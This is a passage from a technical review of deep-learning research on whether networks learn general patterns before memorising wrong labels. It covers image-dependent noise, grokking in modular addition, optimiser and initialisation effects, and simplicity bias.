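(probability that a network predicts the given label after training on the example) − (the same probability when the example was left out)

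A deer labelled "horse" might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Its score is only 0.1, because networks learn the wrong answer from other images. A score of 0.1 can also come from probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, which mean that networks hardly ever fit the label.

Both probabilities were high more often for wrong human labels than for synthetic ones. The networks had failed to fit many of the synthetic labels with low scores. The human errors that networks learned without memorisation tended to form tight clusters of similar images, for example among the deer that people had labelled as horses. In the 2017 paper's terms, fitting such labels is learning a pattern. The study measured networks after training, so it does not show when they learned each label.

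Early predictions are still useful when people make the labelling errors. Early-learning regularisation, which keeps a network's predictions close to its earlier ones, was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate on the human labels of CIFAR-10N than on the synthetic ones. An extended version with two networks and mixup reached 91.1% accuracy when 40% of the human labels were wrong, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training. Early predictions would be unlikely to have helped this much if networks had fitted most human errors from the start.

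### Errors that depend on the image

Some real errors are so regular that a network can predict them for images it has never seen. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, showed this for Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures from the web. If mistakes depended only on an image's true class, a classifier would best match the given labels by choosing the most common label for that class. Using a sample with corrected labels, they calculated that it would still disagree with at least 38% of the given labels. A ResNet-50 trained on half of the data disagreed with only 16% of the labels in the other half. It must have learned some of the rules behind the mistakes, although near-identical product photographs in both halves could also have contributed.

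To study such errors in a controlled setting, Chen and colleagues trained a network on correct labels and averaged its predictions over all epochs. They then picked the images with the highest average probability for a wrong class and relabelled them as that class. They compared this image-dependent noise with the same amount of random noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Networks fitted image-dependent noise faster than random noise, with higher training accuracy throughout. Test accuracy peaked at a lower level and fell less from its peak to the end of training. On MNIST, it began to fall very early. The critical sample ratio still rose during training but stayed lower than with random noise. This is probably because a network can fit errors among ambiguous images by shifting an existing boundary instead of drawing new ones around single images. Chen and colleagues concluded that networks still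 learn general patterns before they memorise image-dependent noise, but that the effect is weaker.

Their noise is an extreme case because it mislabels all of the most confusable images. Hardly any correctly labelled images of the same kind remain, so the wrong label becomes the majority among similar images. If the gradient explanation is right, networks should learn that label early.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured the order in which a network learns individual examples in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*. They defined an example's learning time as the first epoch at which the network has predicted the given label twice in a row. On CIFAR-10 with 40% image-dependent noise, they sorted the 20,000 mislabelled images by learning time into five groups of 4,000. They then trained new networks, each on the 30,000 clean images plus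 one of the groups.

About 12% of the labels were wrong in each of the five training sets, but the earliest-learned group lowered test accuracy the most. A network that had already trained on the clean images also learned this group fastest, so the result does not depend on random starting weights.

In the last hidden layer of a network trained with 20% noise, 53.8% of the mislabelled images learned early were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of the true class, compared with 5.4% of the other mislabelled images. One example of an early-learned error is an airplane in front of a large expanse of sea, labelled "ship". A network that associates blue water with ships will fit this label early by using a simple pattern. Networks can therefore learn simple patterns first and still fit some wrong labels before some correct ones.

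Most methods for noisy data still assume the order reported in 2017. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, starts from it and sorts images by how the network's predictions for them change throughout training. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) also relies on it, but tries to keep correctly labelled images that are hard to learn, which can have losses as high as those of mislabelled ones.

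In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), networks trained on skin-lesion images were about equally uncertain about correctly labelled and mislabelled images early in training. Uncertainty later fell for the correctly labelled images but stayed high for the mislabelled ones. A high loss or an uncertain prediction in the first epochs may therefore be a less reliable sign of a wrong label than experiments with randomly flipped labels suggest. Baygorrea and Gomes, whose timings come from artificial noise, note that if errors depend on the image, their measure of memorisation could also pick up learnable patterns in the noise.

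Yuan and colleagues instead select the examples that the network learned early and check them at a later stage of training. When test performance is about to decline, they remove the examples for which the network now confidently predicts a different label, provided that small changes to the image hardly affect the loss. This improved accuracy on CIFAR, ImageNet and WebVision, a large collection of web images. For the removed examples, the network first predicted the given label and later predicted a different one, which is the reverse of the usual account.

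## Arithmetic tasks with wrong answers

Arithmetic has exact rules, which make it easier to check whether a network has learned a general pattern or a collection of narrower ones. It is hard to tell with images, because nobody can write down the rule that makes a photograph a picture of a ship. In some arithmetic tasks, networks fit wrong answers slightly earlier than right ones. Most experiments with randomly flipped image labels have found the reverse.

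### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The sum of two numbers modulo 113 is the remainder after dividing their ordinary sum by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The numbers from 0 to 112 allow 113² = 12,769 possible additions. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 60 is next to 61. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compare such tasks to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

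For any fixed first number, each of the 113 answers occurs exactly once. One number alone therefore gives no information about the answer, and changing only one of the numbers always changes the answer. A network that has only stored its training sums will get about 1 in 113 of the remaining sums right, while one that has learned the rule will get them all right. However, a network that ignores the order of the two numbers can answer 70 + 60 if it has stored 60 + 70. When half of the sums are used for training, it could reach a test accuracy of about 50% without learning the rule.

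Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, with every answer correct. It fitted almost the whole training set in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance for the first 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. They called this late generalisation grokking. The delay was so long partly because they left out weight decay in this run to emphasise the effect. Delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose more closely together.

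In grokking, a network memorises the training examples first and learns the rule later, the reverse of the order in the 2017 claim, even though no label is wrong. This contradicts the claim only if the rule counts as simple. The rule is short when written as a formula, but it is not at all simple when measured by frequency, because the answer changes with every change of input.

Power and colleagues also replaced up to 3,000 training answers with answers from other sums. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy at about the same time as before, and up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on generalisation. These results are for the whole training set, so they do not show which answers the networks fitted first.

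### Wrong answers fitted first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tracked right and wrong answers separately. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, after replacing a share of the training answers with other random numbers. At a share of 30%, about 1,915 of the roughly 6,400 training sums had wrong answers. Each training step used all the training sums, so an epoch was one step. Most runs lasted 200,000 epochs.

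Accuracy on the wrong answers, which the networks memorised, rose before accuracy on the right ones. This happened with all four optimisers (Adam, AdamW, Muon and plain gradient descent), both in networks large enough to fit every answer and in smaller ones. The gap was wider when fewer answers were wrong. Liu and Lu add that the speeds at which the two accuracies rose did not differ drastically.

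Test accuracy improved only much later, so at this stage the networks were memorising the right answers too. The experiment therefore compares memorising true sums with memorising false ones. It does not show that the networks learned noise before a rule they could already use.

Liu and Lu report the same early order on MNIST, for a three-layer network that also trained on all examples at once. The last column of the table gives the calculated rate at which a network that had memorised nothing would match the wrong labels by chance. Such a network misclassifies some images, and about a ninth of those errors should match a wrong label drawn at random from the other nine classes.

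| Wrong labels | Epoch | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on wrong labels | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

Chance accounts for nearly all of the accuracy on wrong labels. After its first step, the network was worse than chance at recognising digits, and this alone made its accuracy higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. The MNIST result is therefore not evidence of early memorisation, and it does not conflict with the early learning that Baygorrea and Gomes measured on MNIST. The arithmetic result does not have this weakness, because chance could produce an accuracy of at most 0.9% with 113 possible answers.

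### Why the wrong answers have a head start

Liu and Lu explain the order by splitting the total loss into a part from the right answers, R, and a part from the wrong ones, W. A small step of gradient descent on the whole training set lowers each part in proportion to the dot product of its own gradient with the total gradient. Dividing by the number of examples in each group, n_R and n_W, gives a learning speed per example:

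s_R = ∇R · (∇R + ∇W) / n_R

s_W = ∇W · (∇R + ∇W) / n_W

They found that ∇R · ∇W was negative at the start of training, so the gradients for the two groups partly opposed each other, but both speeds were positive. They argue that because there are fewer wrong answers, the same step can have a larger effect on each one.

A difference in group size alone cannot produce this result. Suppose there are 70 right and 30 wrong answers, every example's gradient has length 1, and the gradients within each group are at right angles. The squared lengths of ∇R and ∇W are then 70 and 30, and without any conflict both speeds are 1. If ∇R · ∇W is −10, the speeds fall to 60/70 ≈ 0.86 for the right answers and 20/30 ≈ 0.67 for the wrong ones, so the conflict slows the smaller group more. For the wrong answers to be faster, their gradients must be longer than those of the right answers or reinforce one another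 more.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why wrong sums have this advantage. Early in training, learning one example helps the network learn another if they share one of the two numbers and the answer, because both examples push some of the same weights in the same direction. Two correct sums can't share both, since 5 + 8 and 5 + 9 must have different answers. But the false sum 5 + 8 = 40 shares the 5 and the answer with the true sum 5 + 35 = 40, and may share them with other false sums.

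If training covers the whole table and a share α of the answers is random, a right answer has on average about 2α such partners and a wrong one about 2. With 30% wrong answers, these averages are about 0.6 and 2. Training on half of the table, as Liu and Lu did, halves both numbers. The difference, 2(1 − α) for the whole table, grows as the share of wrong answers falls, which matches the wider gap that Liu and Lu saw at low noise levels.

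Wang and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. First, they took the wrong answers from a second, more irregular rule under which each answer also occurs only once for any fixed first or second number. Wrong sums then no longer match one another, and the only matches are between a right sum and a wrong one. Each match helps one example in each group, so the smaller group gets more help per example. If the explanation is correct, the loss should fall faster on whichever group is smaller, and it did. Group size therefore affects how fast the loss falls through these matches.

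The second test had no wrong answers. Networks learned multiplication modulo 59, 60 and 61 together, each on its own part of the table. Modulo 60, multiplying different numbers by the same factor often gives the same answer. For example, 5 × 15 and 13 × 15 both give 15. Modulo 59 or 61, which are prime, this happens only if the different numbers leave the same remainder or the shared factor leaves none. The loss fell much faster for multiplication modulo 60. An answer's head start therefore depends on how often it coincides with others, not on whether it is wrong. The theory describes only the beginning of training, while the weights are small, and it concerns the loss, which can fall before any answer becomes correct.

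The reversal fits Chatterjee's coherent-gradient hypothesis, so it is less of an exception than it seems. In photographs, most of the agreement between gradients comes from the correct labels, but in an addition table, correct labels initially produce less agreement than random labels do.

### Recovering the rule by frequency filtering

Liu and Lu's networks did eventually learn the rule, even when their answers gave little sign of it. The form it takes is known exactly for networks whose hidden units square their input. Each hidden unit has one weight for every possible first number a, one for every second number b and one for every answer c. In the exact solution, all three sets of weights are waves of the same frequency k:

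- cos(2πka/113 + φ₁) for the first number
- cos(2πkb/113 + φ₂) for the second number
- cos(2πkc/113 + φ₁ + φ₂) for the answer

The unit adds the first two and squares the result. The square contains the product of the two cosines, and multiplying that by the third wave produces a term proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The remaining terms depend on φ₁ and φ₂ and cancel out across many units with different values of these shifts, as *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) also shows. The term above equals 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency hardly separates the right answer from its neighbours, since with k = 1 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. But when the terms for all 56 possible frequencies are added up, the right answer scores 56 and every other answer scores −0.5.

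Liu and Lu guessed that networks with ordinary ReLU units encode the rule in a similar way and use other frequencies to store the wrong answers. They tested this by filtering each trained network:

1. For every hidden unit, find the strongest frequency in its weights for the answers.
2. Keep only that frequency in all three of the unit's sets of weights, and discard the rest.
3. Test the resulting network without training it any further.

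The filtered networks reached nearly perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, which left only about 1,280 correct sums out of 6,400. Networks made from only the discarded frequencies reproduced many of the wrong answers but did poorly on test sums.

The filter could not have created the rule by itself. A single wave in each set of weights produces right answers only if the third wave's shift is the sum of the other two shifts, and in an untrained network the shifts would be random. Liu and Lu found that the shifts roughly met this condition after training, but less closely with more noise. In a transformer trained on wrong answers, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer reduced the memorised fraction from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

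Filtering requires knowing the form of the rule in advance, so it has no direct equivalent for photographs. It also shows what a network contains at the end of training, not when the rule appeared. Applying the filter repeatedly during training would show whether the rule starts to form while the network is still memorising, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

Doshi and colleagues had earlier separated the two kinds of learning by removing whole units. They trained networks with squaring units on half of the sums modulo 97, with 35% of the answers replaced at random. Without weight decay, the networks fitted the wrong answers and still got nearly all the test sums right. When they removed the units with the least wave-like weights first, accuracy on the wrong answers fell while test accuracy stayed high. Removing the most wave-like units first had the opposite effect. In Liu and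 Lu's ReLU networks, removing units helped much less than filtering did, so the rule and the memorised answers seem to share many units there.

With suitable weight decay, Doshi and colleagues found that the networks first reached high accuracy on both the training and test sums, and then unlearned the wrong answers. Training accuracy dropped to about the share of right answers, because the networks now gave the true sum for examples whose training answer was false. This happened at the end of training, which is another reversal of the usual order, since image networks usually give the true answers for mislabeled examples only early in training.

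### Addition in language models

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the same order of learning in a different addition task. They trained a small transformer to complete sums such as "1234+4321=". Both numbers lay between 1000 and 4999, and the training set held 40,000 of the 16 million possible sums. In 5% of the training examples, they replaced the answer with a random number that differed from the true sum in every digit.

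They measured accuracy on the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000 (about 200 epochs), the model gave the true first digit for nearly all of the training sums with wrong answers, although it had never seen their true answers. It began to switch to the wrong answers only after step 5,000. By the end it had memorised them and was still almost perfect on new sums. In a second task, the model had to combine two facts about invented people, such as who mentors Adam and whom that mentor has a crush on. It again gave true answers before switching to the wrong ones, but its accuracy against the true answers never reached 100% on the training questions with wrong answers.

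As in Liu and Lu's networks, the true answers remained inside the model after it had memorised the false ones. Du and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the values in its earlier layers. For sums with false answers, the second layer yielded the true first digit in about 50% of cases and the memorised digit in about 10%. In the third layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

Memorising also depended on steps that the model used for reasoning. In the task about people, the memorised answers became considerably less likely when the group removed the information about the person who links the two facts, for instance Adam's mentor. A model that simply looked up stored answers would not need this information. In the addition task, memorisation changed the activity of existing units only slightly. For 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564 but was given the answer 6108 in training, the activity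 of one important unit fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to other sums stayed broadly the same.

### Comparing the two experiments

Du and colleagues mention grokking as a counterexample to the idea that generalisation always comes first. Their experiment differs from Liu and Lu's in many ways.

| | Liu and Lu | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | addition modulo 113 | ordinary addition of four-digit numbers |
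| Input | one symbol per number | one symbol per digit |
| Network | two layers | transformer with four layers |
| Pretraining | none | none |
| Wrong answers | 30% in the example above | 5% |
| Examples per step | the whole training set | 2,048, about 5% of the training set |
| Accuracy measured on | the complete answer, 113 possibilities | the first digit, 8 possibilities |
| Fitted first | wrong answers, by a small margin | right answers |

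Pretraining cannot explain the disagreement, since neither group used it. The share of wrong answers is also unlikely to explain it, because in Liu and Lu's networks the wrong answers had a larger lead when there were fewer of them. Using a transformer is not enough to make the rule come first either, since Power and colleagues observed grokking in one.

Batch size is a more serious candidate. Liu and Lu expect the early lead of the wrong answers to shrink or disappear with small batches, because a step that helps the network memorise the wrong answers in one batch does little for the different ones in the next. Doshi and colleagues found that smaller batches led networks to ignore more of the wrong answers by the end of training, even without weight decay. However, Power and colleagues generally used batches of at most 512 sums, and their networks still memorised before they learned the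 rule.

The task and the measure, which are hard to separate, seem the most likely explanation. In ordinary addition, either number alone gives some information about the first digit of the sum. If the first number is 3012, the sum must lie between 4012 and 8011, and raising the second number by one rarely changes the sum's first digit. Du and colleagues point out that a model could get the first digit right about half the time by memorising which digit goes with each pair of leading digits. Thousands of examples therefore support the same right answers from the start, as they do in photographs. Modular addition has no such intermediate step, so a network can only memorise until it has found the whole rule.

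Learning the other digits of a sum may also depend on learning the first. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes transformers trained on addition with one digit of every answer replaced by a random one. When the thousands digit was random, the model did not learn any of the lower digits, although these were all correct in the training answers. When the hundreds digit was random, the model still learned the tens and units but took about five times as long. If models generally learn the leading digits first, Du and colleagues' measure would detect generalisation earlier than a measure based on the complete answer.

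Four runs with Liu and Lu's two-layer network could separate the effect of the task from that of batch size. All four would use the numbers from 0 to 112 and 5% wrong answers. In two runs, the network would predict the remainder, as before. In the other two, it would predict only which of eight equal ranges contains the ordinary sum, which imitates the first-digit measure. For each task, one run would use the whole training set at every step, and the other would use batches of about 320 sums, or 5% of the training set, as in Du and colleagues' experiment. Because the range task has only eight possible answers, the analysis would have to subtract chance matches, as in the MNIST table.

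If networks learned the right answers first for the ranges and the wrong answers first for the remainders at both batch sizes, the cause would be the task. If they learned the right remainders first only with small batches, the cause would be batch size. The early lead of wrong answers would then matter little in practice, because most networks are trained on small batches.

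## The part played by the optimiser, the starting weights and the architecture

Training choices other than batch size could also affect what a network learns first. Arpit and colleagues left open whether the learning order comes from SGD, the starting weights, the architecture or the data. Later experiments changed one of these at a time, but most examined the network only after training.

### Starting from weights that fit random labels

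Training normally starts from random weights. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) instead started from the weights of a network that had memorised noise. They made copies of every training image, set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero and gave each copy its own random label. After a network had fitted these labels, they trained it on the original images with the correct labels.

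The table shows the test accuracy (%) of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Data augmentation here means training on randomly cropped and mirrored images, and momentum means adding part of the previous steps to each new one.

| Training on the correct labels | From random weights | From weights fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| SGD with weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
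| SGD with data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| SGD with all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

In every case, the network fitted nearly all of the training set. The two results for plain SGD differ by 29 percentage points, although the images, labels, architecture and optimiser were the same. The data alone therefore cannot determine whether a network learns a simple function that generalises, and plain SGD does not guarantee that it will. From the bad starting weights, SGD changed the weights by only about a fifth of their total length, compared with almost the whole length from random ones, so it seems to have reached a solution close to where it started.

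Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters much more than researchers had thought. The momentum result complicates this conclusion, because momentum does not penalise complicated solutions and still removed nearly all of the damage. They also used only ordinary learning-rate schedules, and they acknowledge that an unusual one might have let plain SGD recover as well. They measured the outcome of training but did not record which images the networks fitted first, so the experiment does not show the order of learning.

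### Why small starting weights lead to stages

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out a detailed theory of the order in which networks learn patterns when their starting weights are very small. They did this for linear networks, in which each unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs.

Suppose such a network has two uncorrelated inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The first output should be 4 times the first input, and the second output should equal the second input. Saxe and colleagues call each of these relationships a mode, with strengths s = 4 and s = 1. If each mode runs through its own hidden unit, with a weight a leading into the unit and a weight b leading out, the network multiplies the input by u = ab. For very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

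da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b are both zero, neither changes, however large the error is. This is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss would fall if the weights moved in the right direction. Weights that start close to zero leave it slowly, so the loss stays level for a while. If a and b start out equal, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and, from a starting value u₀, the solution is

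u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

While u is small, it grows in proportion to e^(8t) for the strong mode but only e^(2t) for the weak one. With u₀ = 0.000001, the formula gives these values:

| Time | u for the strong mode (target 4) | u for the weak mode (target 1) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16.98 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 0.00 | 2.54 |
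| 3 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Between times 3 and 5, the network is near a second saddle. It has learned the strong mode and almost nothing of the weak one, so a network with one hidden unit could do just as well.

If the network had no hidden layer, each output would depend on a single weight u, which changes at the rate s − u, and both modes would be 63% complete at time 1. The data and gradient descent are the same with or without the hidden layer, so the stages must come from multiplying two small weights. Which mode is learned first still depends on the data, and two equally strong modes would be learned together. A mode's strength is a correlation over the whole training set, so patterns shared by many examples tend to be stronger than the peculiarities of a single example.

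In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extended this account to other kinds of network. They call a function simple if the architecture can express it with few units, where a unit may be a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or one of a transformer's attention heads. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one. Training moves from a saddle where the network behaves as if it had one unit to a saddle where it behaves as if it had two, and so on.

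In some architectures, the order of learning depends on differences between the starting weights rather than on the strengths of the modes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a weight v that grows at the rate v². If one weight starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first reaches 1 at time 49, when the second is still below 0.02. A unit with a small initial lead can therefore develop long before the next. Making all the modes equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks, as the theory predicts, but only shortened them in a simplified attention layer.

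The theory analyses training only in two-layer networks, although simulations of many deeper ones show similar stages. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and large enough ones remove them. Networks with tanh units, which level off for large inputs, probably do not follow the pattern in general, even though Saxe and colleagues had seen similar curves in one such network.

Two other theoretical studies examine the first saddle in deep networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that on the best path away from it, one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers, which fits the idea of a simple first step. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, found that if a network with smooth units has a single output, all the target features it can detect at this stage start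 to grow together, in fixed proportions, rather than appearing one at a time. Many two-class tasks need only one output, so the two-mode example may be a poor guide to how training on them begins.

### Adam and Muon

The strong mode in the example grows faster because its gradients are larger. Adam, the most common alternative to SGD, reduces this advantage by dividing each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If two weights have steady gradients of 4 and 1, SGD changes the first weight four times as much as the second, while Adam changes both by about the same amount.

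Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared SGD and Adam by training a two-layer network to distinguish zeros from ones and twos. Each training image had a coloured patch in one corner, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. In the test images the colours were swapped. The network classified 66.6% of the test images correctly after training with SGD and 86% after training with Adam, so it relied less on the colour when trained with Adam.

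They also measured how often each network agreed with a linear classifier. Agreement was 95.5% for SGD and 84% for Adam, which they took as evidence that Adam produces a more complex decision boundary. However, this measurement adds little to what the accuracies already show. The SGD network and the linear classifier disagreed on only 4.5% of the images, so the linear classifier's accuracy is at most 4.5 points higher than the SGD network's, or 71.1%. The Adam network was right on 86% of the images, so it must disagree with the linear classifier on at least 14.9% of them, which is close to the measured 16%.

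Their theoretical result gives better support. For artificial data with one cluster of points in one class and two clusters in the other, they proved that gradient descent produces a straight boundary. A simplified version of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, produces a bent boundary that is closer to the best possible one. The gain on such data was small, at 0.32 percentage points in one experiment with ordinary Adam.

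Shah and colleagues had found that networks relied only on the simplest feature, whichever optimiser was used. Vasudeva and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of digits and photographs, but the digit now matched the label in only 95% of the training images, while the photograph always did. Accuracy on each network's worst group of test images was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Adam evidently weakened the preference for the digit without removing it. When they retrained only the last layer on data in which the digit did not help predict the label, the figures rose to 71.0% and 84.7%, so even the SGD network had already learned a good deal about the photographs but had not been using it.

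Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, goes further than Adam. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix and rescales each step to have about the same strength in every independent direction. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines how this affects the stages described above. With a simplified form of Muon, all the weights in the two-mode example grow at the same constant rate, so u = t² for both modes. The weak mode reaches its target of 1 at time 1, and the strong mode reaches its target of 4 at time 2. There is no plateau, and the network never passes through a stage in which it has learned only the strong mode.

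Losing these stages can make a network generalise worse. In one experiment, a network received the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own code, and had to send the same four answers to seven destinations. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. The network trained with SGD learned the common rule and answered correctly for the other 35 combinations, whereas the one trained with simplified Muon memorised its training combinations. In another experiment, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The one trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon could not.

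Dragutinović and colleagues also tested the claim that SGD's preference for simple features makes it worse at avoiding shortcuts. They added a bright pixel to each MNIST image, whose position gave away the digit. When the pixel was faint, a convolutional network trained with SGD relied on it less than one trained with Muon, and was more accurate on digits without the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better. SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, which helps only if that feature is the right one to use. These are all small tasks, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train very large models stably with SGD.

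The optimiser seems to matter less for whether networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes saw this usual order on MNIST with Adam, and Liu and Lu saw the reverse in modular addition with every optimiser they tried.

### Simple functions without gradient descent

Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) proposed a rival explanation in which gradient descent matters much less. In their account, networks generalise because most settings of their weights produce simple functions, so almost any method of finding weights that fit the training set would tend to find a simple function.

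A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows how this can happen. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero and "no" otherwise. If the two weights and the constant can each be −1, 0 or 1, the 27 possible settings produce 13 different functions. Twelve settings always give "no" and four always give "yes". Each of the other eleven functions, such as "yes if both inputs are 1", comes from only one setting.

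Suppose the training set contains two examples, the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled "no". Four functions fit these examples, but 12 of the 15 settings that produce them give "no" for every input. Someone who drew settings at random until one fitted would therefore get this constant function 80% of the time.

According to Belrose and colleagues, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated how likely random weights are to produce each function, given that they fit the training set perfectly. These estimates correlated well with how often SGD-based training found the same functions. Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew complete sets of random weights until one classified every training example correctly. On very small training sets, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with SGD.

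Random search is hard to extend beyond small training sets. If a random network had an even chance of classifying each example correctly in a two-class task, it would fit 20 examples about once in a million draws and 50 examples about once in 10¹⁵. A bias towards simple functions improves these odds when the true rule is simple, but random search is still hopeless for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Gradient descent might play a larger part in training at that scale.

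The bad solutions that Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas found may be rare among all the weights that fit the data, so they do not refute this explanation. They do show that the abundance of simple functions does not guarantee that training will find one if it starts from bad weights and moves only a short distance.

A more direct test is to keep the random starting weights the same and change the training procedure. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, training a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with starting weights at 25 different scales. With SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128, training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Test accuracy varied by only 4.3 points with Adam and 4.0 with Muon.

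Training with SGD for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed the result. Das and colleagues had deliberately put SGD at a disadvantage by using a low learning rate. A standard SGD recipe with a higher rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation reached 94.2%, whatever the scale of the starting weights. Large starting weights may make simple functions less common, which would explain the poor results with SGD at the low rate. But other training procedures did well despite large starting weights, so the preference for simple functions in random weights cannot by itself explain how well the trained network generalises.

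Even if Valle-Pérez and colleagues are right about the end result, their explanation does not account for the order in which a network learns. In a random search every draw is independent, so the network does not learn one thing before another. If some training labels are wrong, the search accepts only networks that fit them, so there is no early stage in which the network gives mislabelled images their true class.

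Mickisch and colleagues measured distances to decision boundaries, and their results suggest that the function became simpler during the first epoch. This does not fit well with one possible explanation, that ordinary training has to go from simple to complex because it starts from random weights, which usually give a simple function.

### Transformers and parity tasks

Teney and colleagues had already traced part of the preference for simplicity to the activation function. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared whole architectures by training transformers and fully connected networks on noisy parity tasks. In a parity task, the input is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones. If the subset is the first and third bits, the answer for 1011 is even because both are ones, and the answer for 1001 is odd because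 only the first is. Knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help, just as knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't help in modular addition.

Paren used subsets of about half the bits and controlled the difficulty by changing the length of the string. Paren added noise by making some of the answers wrong. Transformers coped better with the noise and overfitted less than the fully connected networks, but they had trouble learning long parities even when these predicted the label very well. The fully connected networks kept improving on long parities as the training set grew. Paren attributes both differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers.

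However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks at the same width setting, and only the transformers used dropout and weight decay. Dropout slowed the memorisation of random labels in Arpit and colleagues' experiments, so it may explain some of the transformers' resistance to noise.

When Paren limited training to 10,000 steps, giving the transformers more distinct examples sometimes lowered their final accuracy. Their accuracy on the training set was also low, so they had learned too slowly rather than overfitted. The effect weakened but did not disappear when Paren lengthened training in proportion to the number of examples. Marty and colleagues, who found that more data leads networks to use more complex features, trained every network until it stopped improving.

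Parity also shows that a function can be simple to represent and still hard to find. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, studied parities that depend on k out of D bits. Once the relevant bits are known, a network needs only about k hidden units, however large D is. To discover them from imprecise gradients, an idealised learner needs a number of sufficiently different features that grows roughly as

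D^(k−1) × τ²

where τ is the size of the errors in the gradients. With three relevant bits and the same τ, doubling the length of the string quadruples this number. Under the definition that Zhang, Saxe and Latham use, which counts the units needed to express a function, such a parity is simple, although a network may take a long time to learn it.

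## Language models and image generators

Most networks in the earlier sections were trained on examples labelled with one right answer, so experimenters could add wrong labels and record when the network fitted them. Language models learn to predict the next token, and image generators learn to make pictures like their training pictures, usually without such labels. For both, memorising means reproducing training items. The closest equivalent of the 2017 question is whether such a model can produce good new items before it starts to reproduce training items.

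### What counts as a copy

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) compare each generated image with the two most similar training images. They count it as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. An image at distances 2 and 10 counts as a copy, but one at distances 8 and 10 does not. The rule would miss copies of a picture that appears twice in the training set, because both distances would be small.

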